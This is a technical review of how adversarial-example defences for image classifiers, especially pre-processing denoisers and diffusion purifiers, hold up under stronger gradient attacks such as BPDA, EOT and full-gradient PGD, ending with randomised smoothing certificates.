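Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong grey-box (defence-unaware) attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. They credited its randomness and lack of usable gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reproduced the results, then attacked the defences knowing everything except the random draws. They used EOT against cropping and rescaling, BPDA with the identity stand-in against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both methods against total variance minimisation and quilting. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell from over 60% to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

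Xie and colleagues proposed randomly resizing each image to between 299 and 330 pixels a side and placing it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of these combinations and left an accuracy of 32.8%. They considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0% with perturbations of about 8/255, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten runs.

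The common cause was obfuscated gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner name three sources of these: rounding, randomness and very long computations. In the long computations typical of purifiers, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can sometimes avoid passing a gradient through such a computation by searching only among images that the pre-processing leaves unchanged.

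Five signs suggest that a defence relies on obfuscated gradients:

- one-step attacks do better than PGD
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones
- random guesses find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss
- a larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful
- some accuracy remains even when the budget is unlimited

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% under an attack transferred from another model. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump in the encoding, reduced accuracy to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which doesn't use the encoding, kept 47% in the same study. The encoding's inventors had trained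 against a weak attack, so the combined defence was worse than adversarial training alone.

A defense that shows none of these signs may still obfuscate gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

HGD is an ordinary network with usable gradients and no randomness, so attacking it required neither BPDA nor EOT. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. At 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 75.2% that Liao and colleagues had measured, and every targeted attack produced the label that the attacker wanted. The original test had also used attacks of only one or four steps, so knowledge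 of the denoiser may not explain the whole drop. The result still shows that HGD does not withstand an attacker who knows about it.

The same paper covers a randomised defence from *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018). The defence replaces random pixels with nearby ones, mostly outside the regions that matter for classification, and then removes the resulting noise. With BPDA, Athalye and Carlini again reduced accuracy to 0%.

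Liao and colleagues were less concerned about such attacks because attackers rarely have a deployed system's weights. Athalye and Carlini reply that an attacker without the weights can still suspect that the system uses a denoiser. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

### A denoiser can weaken a robust classifier

HGD protected a classifier with ordinary training, which had almost no robustness to lose, but a denoiser can make an adversarially trained classifier less robust. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed HGD and two other trained denoisers in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Their attacker knew both networks and attacked them as a single model. They found that adding a denoiser could significantly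 reduce robust accuracy, and named this the robustness degradation effect.

They identify two causes. First, the denoisers were trained only on attacks against the classifier, which don't resemble attacks on the whole pipeline. Retraining on attacks against the pipeline helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Second, the denoiser is itself a neural network that an attacker can manipulate. In their example, denoising increased the average distance between the attacked and clean images from 7.51 to 18.68, measured as the sum of all absolute changes.

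This growth is a particular problem for an adversarially trained classifier, which is prepared only for perturbations up to a fixed size. If the denoiser more than doubles a perturbation, the classifier may receive one larger than it was trained to handle. Zhou and colleagues propose training the denoiser against attacks on the full pipeline while also penalising its own vulnerability, and report that this reduces the effect.

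### Why more randomness doesn't solve the problem

After 2018, some researchers responded to EOT by adding more randomness. One defence, BaRT, draws on 25 transformations with random settings. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) studies how much such randomness contributes to robustness. The attacker in the paper knows all the possible transformations and their probabilities, but not the outcome of the random draw.

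Most of the earlier defences were so weakly randomised that EOT was unnecessary. Against Xie and colleagues' resizing, 200 rounds of PGD with one random draw per round succeeded on every image, whereas the original evaluation had used 30,000 gradient computations. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, 1,000 rounds succeeded 99% of the time. Each round of PGD uses a new random draw, so many small steps average out the randomness even without EOT. EOT helped only when the noise was stronger. With 1,000 gradient computations against one such defence, Gao and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when they averaged ten draws per round, and 34.8% when they used one.

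Strong randomness has a different drawback. It confuses the classifier on clean images too, so defenders retrain the classifier on transformed images or take a vote over many runs. Both make the pipeline more invariant, meaning that its answer depends less on the random setting. A classifier F is perfectly invariant if

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every setting θ and every input x

In that case, the pipeline gives the same answers as the bare classifier and has the same adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues prove a trade-off between invariance and robustness in a simple model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may shift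 the input by 0.5, their formulas give these values:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, adjusted classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, adjusted classifier, vote over very many runs | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

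Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, in which the random shift helps at first but the benefit disappears as clean accuracy recovers. As a share of all inputs, however, robust accuracy is never higher with the defence than without it. The defended classifier makes more errors without an attack, and the third column leaves these out because it counts only the images the classifier originally got right.

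Their experiments on photographs show the same trade-off. Retraining a classifier on images transformed by a smaller version of BaRT raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack success rate also rose, to nearly 100%. They accept that random transformations can hinder an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can make only a few queries. But an attacker may be able to infer the transformations and then average over them privately.

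### Where the identity stand-in works

The 2018 attack on JPEG used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in, and testers have since used the same method against many other defences. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain why it works better against some than others. They measured how much different denoisers change a clean image. Filters and JPEG returned nearly the same image, but diffusion-based purifiers, which add noise and then rebuild the picture, made larger, structured changes. The identity function's gradient is therefore a poor match for a purifier's.

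Their attack results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because they measure transfer. The attacker knew the classifier and a substitute denoiser but had no access to the denoiser in the target pipeline. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at 4/255 against three simple denoisers and DiffPure, a diffusion purifier.

| How the attacker built the perturbation | Mean filter | Noise, then Gaussian blur | JPEG | DiffPure |
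|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 31.4% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| BPDA and EOT, with a small diffusion purifier as substitute | 77.6% | 81.8% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| True gradients and EOT, same substitute | 94.2% | 96.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |
| True gradients through a mean filter | 100.0% | 100.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |

The last row includes a white-box test, because the mean filter is both the substitute and the target there. The filter seems to stop more than two thirds of PGD attacks computed on the classifier alone, but every attack succeeds when PGD uses the true gradients through the filter, as the four-pixel example would suggest.

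The same example also shows a gap in Wang and colleagues' explanation. The averaging denoiser returns the clean picture exactly, yet BPDA with the identity stand-in fails against it, so a small change to clean images doesn't guarantee that the stand-in will work. BPDA also fails against DiffPure, so high accuracy under BPDA is weak evidence of how a diffusion purifier would fare against an attack that computes gradients through the diffusion process.

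### Small networks on cameras and other devices

Simple denoisers remain attractive for devices with little computing power because they take under a millisecond per image and require no retraining. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, September 2026) tested six: Gaussian blur, JPEG, median filtering, bit-depth reduction, resizing, and blur followed by JPEG. The tests used three classifiers: ResNet50, which is fairly large, and MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which are smaller and common on such devices. All three labelled the 500 chosen images correctly. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but not the denoiser, and used only FGSM, the one-step attack.

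Even against this weak attacker, the best denoiser restored the correct label for only 52.23% of attacked images on ResNet50, 25.99% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. The attack budget was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about an eighth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image and too small for such a file to store. At a budget of 0.01, or about 1.3 steps, every denoiser restored the correct label for fewer than 9% of the images on MobileNetV2.

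The EfficientNetB0 figure may be an artefact. Neither the measured image distortion nor the recovery rate changed with the budget, and Mukta and colleagues attribute the constant distortion to scaling inside the network. They argue that the design of the smaller networks causes the failure, but three networks and one attack are too few to establish that. The effect on unattacked images is easier to interpret. Rounding to 4 bits lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on them by 43 percentage points.

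They suggest using the denoisers to detect attacks instead, by rejecting an image if denoising it changes the classifier's output too much. Their results make this doubtful, because denoising also changed many of the classifier's answers on clean images. They didn't measure how often the rule would reject clean images.

In other settings, simple denoisers can do much better against an attacker who doesn't know about them. In *MissClick* (2026), JPEG compression and blur sharply reduced the success of an attack on models that locate buttons in screenshots, though the paper notes that this doesn't establish robustness to an attack optimised through the pre-processing.

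## How robust are diffusion purifiers when the whole defence is attacked?

BPDA with the identity stand-in is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, so they looked very robust at first. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure, the best-known purifier, had a robust accuracy of about 70% to 92% in tests with poor gradients. Attacks with better gradients through the whole purifier reduce this to about 40% to 50%, or less if a single wrong answer in several runs counts as a failure. An undefended classifier has 0% robust accuracy, so the purifier helps, but the best adversarially trained models are more robust.

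These figures are harder to interpret because the purifier's output is random. The same image may be classified as a panda after one run and a gibbon after the next, so the purifier's score also depends on how many runs the tester makes and how the results are combined.

### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes random noise from images. Its developers add known amounts of Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve, one for each pixel value) to clean images and train the network to predict that noise. The trained model can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a method that uses such a model to clean attacked images.

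1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise). The usual level for CIFAR-10 is 0.1.
2. Scale the upload down slightly and add noise: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. Here z is a list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Run the reverse process. The network estimates the noise in the current picture, removes a little of it, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. At t* = 0.1 this usually takes 100 steps.
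4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The choice of t* is a compromise, which Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured by varying the number of noise steps out of a possible 1,000. Their noise schedule and the usual pixel scale from −1 to 1 give these amounts:

| Noise steps | Factor applied to the picture | Standard deviation of the noise, in brightness steps |
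|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 41 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 99 |

An attack at 8/255 makes smaller changes than this noise, but it coordinates them across the whole picture. With only 30 noise steps, enough of this pattern can survive for the reverse process to restore it along with the panda. With 300, little of the panda is left, and the model generates the missing content, which may belong to another animal. In Lee and Kim's tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy increased until 200 noise steps and then fell.

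A related purifier, GDMP, is designed to avoid this loss of content. It purifies each CIFAR-10 image four times with less noise, and uses guidance to steer every denoising step towards the uploaded image.

### Three ways to get a gradient

The standard way to compute the gradient that PGD needs is backpropagation, which stores the network's internal values during the forward pass and uses them in the backward pass. A purifier runs a large network a hundred times in a row, and memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes.

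Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with the adjoint method, which treats purification as a continuous process and solves a second equation to compute the gradient without storing the intermediate steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process instead. The attacker adds the same amount of noise but removes it in fewer, longer steps, for example 10 rather than 100. The attacker then computes the exact gradient of this shorter purifier by ordinary backpropagation and uses it to approximate the gradient of the real one. The tester still runs the finished attack image through the real purifier.

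Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the full process by trading time for memory:

1. Run the purifier forwards and save the picture and the random numbers at each step, but not the network's internal values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the final picture.
3. Load the picture from before the last step, repeat that one step with the same random numbers, and pass the gradient back through it.
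4. Discard the internal values and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the upload.

If D is one denoising step, so that xₜ₋₁ = D(xₜ, zₜ), each pass through item 3 applies the chain rule once:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ

The computer holds the internal values of only one step at a time, and the saved pictures take up little space. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) built their attack on this technique in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They found that it took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, which ran out of memory after 150 steps on one of their purifiers. They list *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a diffusion model designed for purification, among earlier work that used similar techniques to strengthen attacks.

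On the same hardware, their attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image with checkpointing, about 4 with the surrogate and 23 with the adjoint method, which was also less exact than checkpointing. One full experiment on DiffPure took them nine days for 510 images, which helps explain why researchers test purifiers on small samples.

### How better gradients lowered the scores

Lee and Kim attacked several purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using 200 rounds of PGD and averaging each gradient over 20 draws. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the surrogate. GDMP kept 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate. DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0% under an attack with direct gradients.

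The type of attack also mattered. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for testing diffusion purifiers, using the gradient of the full process when memory allows and the surrogate otherwise.

Poor gradients can also hide the harm that a design choice does. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with two kinds of guidance and without any:

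| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Towards similar pixel values | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Towards similar visual structure | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under the better attack, the structural version of guidance raises clean accuracy by 6 points but lowers robust accuracy by over 31, probably because guidance pulls the output back towards the upload, which contains the adversarial perturbation. Under BPDA, guidance seems to raise clean accuracy with almost no loss of robust accuracy.

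SODEF, another defence in the same study, appeared to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when Lee and Kim computed gradients with the adjoint method. When they used full gradients, robust accuracy with SODEF was 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

Du and colleagues attacked three purifiers, first with approximate gradients and then with exact ones. The first purifier is DiffPure, which they call the score-SDE purifier because it follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE). The second uses DDPM, a diffusion model with discrete steps. The third is energy-based and uses a network that assigns each image an "energy", which is low for natural-looking images. It moves the uploaded image towards lower energy in 1,500 small, noisy steps. The attacks ran for 100 rounds with 20 draws per gradient, and the scores combine 50 draws per image.

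| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-SDE (DiffPure) | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| DDPM | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

BPDA overstated robust accuracy by 41 to 44 points in every row. PGD with automatic step sizes gave almost the same results as ordinary PGD, including a robust accuracy of 42.75% for DiffPure. The classifier alone labels 95.10% of these clean images correctly, so purification lowers clean accuracy by anywhere from about 2 points for DiffPure to almost 11 for the energy-based purifier.

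With the surrogate, Du and colleagues measured 50.59% accuracy on the same images, about 9 points above their full-gradient result and much closer to it than BPDA came. With the adjoint method, DiffPure kept 91.67% accuracy on a smaller sample of 100 images, just below its clean accuracy of 93.33%. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one common classifier, compared with 40.93% in the original paper, though they used only 100 images.

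The energy-based result comes with a qualification. With U for the energy and η for the step size, one step of this purifier is

x′ = x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · z

To pass a gradient back through the step, the attacker multiplies it by the derivative of x′ with respect to x, which is I − (η²/2) · ∇²U(x). Here I is the identity matrix and ∇²U is the second derivative of the energy. The original network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of each step is then just I, which leaves the gradient unchanged. The "exact" gradient is therefore the same as the one from BPDA with the identity stand-in.

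Du and colleagues therefore retrained the network with smooth curves in place of the sharp bends, and the 6.08% is the result for this version. Under BPDA, the weak attack, the original scored 53.5% and the smooth version 49.80%. These similar scores make it likely that the original is also fragile, but don't prove it.

### Purifiers compared with adversarial training

Lee and Kim also attacked adversarially trained models with PGD. With classifiers of the same size, the best kept 66.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with DiffPure's 46.84%. They then designed an improved purifier that runs eight rounds of purification with gradually increasing noise and combines ten runs. It reached 55.82% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 4/255 it kept 42.15%, slightly more than the 39.11% of the best adversarially trained model they tested. Their ImageNet attack used only 20 rounds, however, and relied on surrogate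 gradients where full ones didn't fit into memory.

Combining adversarial training with a diffusion purifier did not help. One adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% on its own, 58.24% with a purifier using 100 noise steps, and 52.97% with one using 200. Zhou and colleagues found a similar robustness degradation effect with simpler trained denoisers.

### Mistakes in the code for exact gradients

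Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the software repeats each step correctly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) inspected earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers and found several faults. In one, rounding gave the repeated steps slightly different time values. The differences accumulated over the 100 steps, and in a test on one image the gradient error grew as large as the gradient itself.

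Other attacks left out guidance when computing gradients. In a guided purifier, the uploaded image is both the starting picture and the target that guides each step, so an attack that computes gradients only through the starting picture misses part of the gradient. The omission is most serious for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the upload only as a guide. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 draws.

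Their headline improvement on DiffPure is less convincing. They report lowering its accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05%, and cite *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) for the higher figure. But Liu and colleagues got 62.11% with a version they had trained further to resist attacks. For the plain version they reported 55.96%, and 48.93% under a longer attack with 200 rounds and 20 draws per gradient. Most of the 14-point difference therefore does not come from faulty gradients.

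Kassis and colleagues provide stronger evidence by rerunning existing attacks with corrected code. One is DiffAttack, by Kang, Song and Li, which targets the intermediate images as well as the final classification. In a test that counts an image as robust only if it is classified correctly in all ten random draws, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 33.79% with the old code and 15.63% with the corrected code. GDMP's fell from 37.7% to 3.91%. With correct gradients, DiffAttack's extra losses brought no clear benefit over a standard attack, and they made the attack weaker on one ImageNet classifier.

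Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy with the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 are fairly close when the score depends on one purification of each image or on an average of many. Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, Kassis and colleagues 48.05%, and Du and colleagues 41.76%. Each group used between 256 and 512 images, so sampling error alone can account for several points. All three figures are still upper bounds. When Kassis and colleagues applied a stricter rule, purifying each attacked image 20 times and counting any error as a successful attack, robust accuracy was only 30.86%.

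### One draw, many tries or a majority vote

Suppose an attacker has altered a panda photograph so that each random run of the purifier leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.2. If the service purifies each upload once, an attacker who uploads the photograph ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If the service purifies each upload many times and takes a majority vote, the attack almost always fails.

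| Rule for counting the image as correct | Each draw errs with probability 0.2 | Each draw errs with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One draw is correct | 80% | 40% |
| All of ten draws are correct | 11% | 0.01% |
| Most of 51 draws are correct | over 99.9999% | about 7% |

The figures in each column are for the same purifier and the same attacked photograph. Taking a majority vote across draws makes errors less likely on images that are misclassified in fewer than half of the draws, and more likely on the rest.

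Kassis and colleagues measured both extremes on 256 CIFAR-10 images with ten draws per image. Under their "worst-case" score, an attack succeeds if any of the ten draws is misclassified.

| Purifier and gradient | Worst case of ten draws | Majority of ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure, full gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP, full gradients | 7.03% | 16.80% |

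Even with BPDA's poor gradients, repeated tries defeat DiffPure on about two thirds of the images. Kassis and colleagues argue that this threat is realistic. A login system may block someone after ten attempts, but a spammer or phisher can often resubmit without limit. They conclude that a service should never rely on a single purification and recommend majority voting. With DiffPure's usual settings, a vote over ten draws takes 1,000 runs of the diffusion network per upload. The vote also gives only partial protection, and it fails against their separate attack, which uses smooth, low-frequency changes that aren't bound by an ℓ∞ budget.

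The worst-case score is harsher than a test with ten uploads, because the attack checks ten random draws after each of up to 100 rounds and stops at the first success. A real attacker could do the same on a private copy of the defence, but the service will make new random draws when it receives the finished image, so a success that depended on one lucky draw may not happen again.

Du and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their tests, the attack saves its final images, and a separate program purifies each one 50 times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's outputs. Kang, Song and Li had reported that DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack and scored it their way, DiffPure kept 61.57%. For the DDPM purifier, the figure rose from 54.69% to 67.65%. They used their own sample of images, which may explain some of the difference,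 but they also found that scoring an attack by its first success can overstate its strength and make the purifier look too weak.

Their results also follow the pattern in the probability table, although they average outputs instead of counting votes. Increasing the number of draws from 1 to 50 raised DiffPure's accuracy under DiffAttack from 55.49% to 61.57%, but lowered it under their own attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. This would be expected if the weaker attack leaves many images misclassified on a minority of draws, and the stronger attack causes more of them to be misclassified on a majority.

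More draws also make a test's results more repeatable. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack three times on 60 images, the scores with a single draw were 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 draws, they ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%.

### Does the protection come from natural images or from randomness?

Nie and colleagues explained DiffPure's robustness through the noise it adds. Clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as the noise increases, so the reverse process should produce similar results from both. Many researchers describe this as projection: the purifier moves an attacked picture back to the set of natural images, where the classifier works well. For an ideal diffusion model, the probability of producing an output x̂ from an upload x is proportional to

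p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

The factor p(x̂) is high for natural images, and the other factor is higher for images close to the upload, so an unnatural output should be very unlikely.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the attacker the random numbers as well as the model. If the robustness came mainly from projection, this knowledge should make little difference. They compared a DDPM purifier, which adds random noise at the start and during every denoising step, with a DDIM purifier, which adds it only at the start. Under an ordinary white-box attack, accuracy was 47.27% with the DDPM purifier and 42.19% with the DDIM purifier.

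The DDIM purifier lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the noise added at the start. The DDPM purifier kept a significant part until the attacker also knew the noise in the denoising steps, and then lost most of it. When the noise is known, the loss rises steeply in a direction that differs from the average gradient EOT estimates. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly by hiding the most effective direction, and that they are poor at removing adversarial perturbations.

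The test shows that randomness is necessary, but the test also makes the attacker's task much easier, because the perturbation has to work on only one known draw. To defeat a vote, the same perturbation has to work on most draws, including ones the attacker has never seen. A vote could therefore be robust even if an attacker could defeat any single draw known in advance.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that lucky draws don't fully explain DiffPure's accuracy under attack. DiffPure keeps 41.76% accuracy even when averaging 50 draws makes its decision nearly deterministic. But the attacker estimated each gradient from only 20 draws, so some of that accuracy may come from noisy gradients rather than successful purification.

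Kassis and colleagues also reject projection, for a different reason. The ideal formula assumes a perfect diffusion model, but the real one is a neural network that an attacker can manipulate. Write p(x̂ | x) for the probability that the purifier turns upload x into x̂. The probability of a wrong answer is then

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂) · p(x̂ | x) dx̂

For a fixed output x̂, the classifier's error probability doesn't depend on x, so the attacker can raise Q only by changing which outputs the purifier is likely to produce. Kassis and colleagues conclude that a standard attack with accurate gradients makes the purifier itself generate adversarial images.

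The same argument holds for any random pre-processing, and it doesn't establish how far an attacker can shift the outputs within a given budget. A successful attack also doesn't have to produce an unnatural image. If a purifier turned the panda into a realistic gibbon, it would have projected the input onto the set of natural images and still caused an error.

The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. Both deny that projection explains the measured robustness. Liu and colleagues attribute most of it to randomness. Kassis and colleagues attribute the high scores to faulty gradients and single-draw tests, and they object to treating randomness as a reliable barrier to gradient attacks. But they also credit randomness for the 39.45% robustness that remains under their majority vote.

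Liu and colleagues also show that training can make a purifier better at removing attacks. They trained the diffusion model further on pictures that contained adversarial perturbations as well as ordinary noise. This raised DiffPure's accuracy under their longer attack from 48.93% to 55.76%. Their retrained purifiers also did better when the attacker knew the random numbers, so that improvement can't come from hidden randomness.

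### How recent defences were tested

Purifiers' robustness scores are comparable only if the attacks used to test them are comparable. *NADD* and *PurSAMERE*, both from 2026, claim better results than earlier purifiers, but their attacks used very different gradients.

*NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's recommendations and seriously tests the whole defence. Its purifier needs only 38 denoising steps, so the tests can use full gradients, and they use the surrogate where full gradients don't fit into memory. The attacks average each gradient over 20 draws. Scores based on the surrogate may still be several points too high, given the 9-point difference Du and colleagues found for DiffPure.

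*PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a purifier that can run with a fixed random seed. Its main white-box attack gives the attacker the seed, so a good score can't be due to lucky draws. But the attack uses BPDA, with 20 or 200 rounds, and another test attacks the classifier without the purifier. The paper acknowledges that BPDA's gradient is approximate and relies on enough rounds to make the attack strong. More rounds don't help if the gradient points the wrong way, as the four-pixel example in the previous section showed. The claim of superior robustness remains unproven until someone attacks the purifier with better gradients. DiffPure's 44-point drop is a reason for doubt, but it can't be used as an estimate for this purifier because the designs differ.

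*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) addresses both gradients and scoring in its tests of purifiers for software agents that read web pages. It uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step. Rescoring the attacked pages on 32 fresh draws changed the robust accuracy of three purifiers by at most 2.6 points. Running the attack for longer had a larger effect, lowering one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points on a sample of 20 pages.

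## Does the protection extend to other sizes and kinds of perturbation?

Nearly all the scores for diffusion purifiers in the previous section come from the ℓ∞ threat model, in which the attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. An attacker could instead concentrate the change in a few pixels, or spread a larger change smoothly across the picture. For small changes measured in ℓ2, a denoiser can be part of a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For larger changes and other kinds of change, the evidence again comes from attacks, and some purifiers that keep much of their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks lose all of it under attacks that use smooth changes.

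### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen and colleagues (2019) built a smoothed classifier from an ordinary classifier f. The smoothed classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the upload, runs f on every copy and returns the most frequent answer.

Suppose f answers "panda" on a noisy copy of the photograph x with probability p, and gives the next most likely answer with probability q. The theorem, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) restate in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, guarantees that the smoothed classifier also answers "panda" for every picture x′ with

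‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Since q is at most 1 − p, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals −Φ⁻¹(p), there is a simpler formula for the certified radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The guarantee works because noise makes nearby pictures hard to tell apart. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two overlapping clouds, so f must give many of the same answers on both. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to that move, with all the "panda" answers on the side the picture is leaving. The probability of "panda" then falls from p to

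Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

No other arrangement of the answers can make it fall further. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the formula gives these values:

| Size of the change in ℓ2 | Lowest possible probability of "panda" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 68% |
| 0.30 | 53% |
| 0.32 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 38% |

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the standard procedure estimates it. With Hedayatnia and colleagues' settings, the procedure works as follows.

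1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent answer.
2. Run f on 10,000 new noisy copies and count how often this answer occurs.
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit for p that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, return the answer and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If about 9,100 of the 10,000 copies give "panda", the lower limit is 0.9. Even if all of them do, the limit is only 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 0.80 at σ = 0.25. A larger radius requires more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the pictures harder to classify.

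### Why the guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the defence

A robustness score from PGD depends on how good the attack's search is, whereas the certificate is computed without a search. Its formula covers the worst classifier consistent with p and the worst change of a given length, so better gradients, more rounds or full knowledge of the weights cannot reduce the radius. Obfuscated gradients don't affect the radius either, because it is computed without gradients.

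The service needs to keep its future random numbers secret. If it reused the same 10,000 noise patterns and the attacker knew them, the attacker could look for a picture on which those patterns give the wrong majority, and the 99.9% confidence would no longer apply. Fresh noise for each upload prevents this. Kerckhoffs' principle allows this kind of secret because it is small and replaceable.

The certificate also applies to a picture that has already been attacked. If the service computes a radius of 0.32 for the upload, the exact smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture within 0.32 of it, including the unaltered original if the attacker changed it by less than that. That answer may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above r.

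### Adding a denoiser

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on images with noise of σ = 0.25, a standard deviation of about 64 brightness steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) instead keeps the existing classifier and puts a trained denoiser D between the noise and f. The theorem holds for any classifier, so it also holds for f(D(·)), provided the service adds the noise before it denoises.

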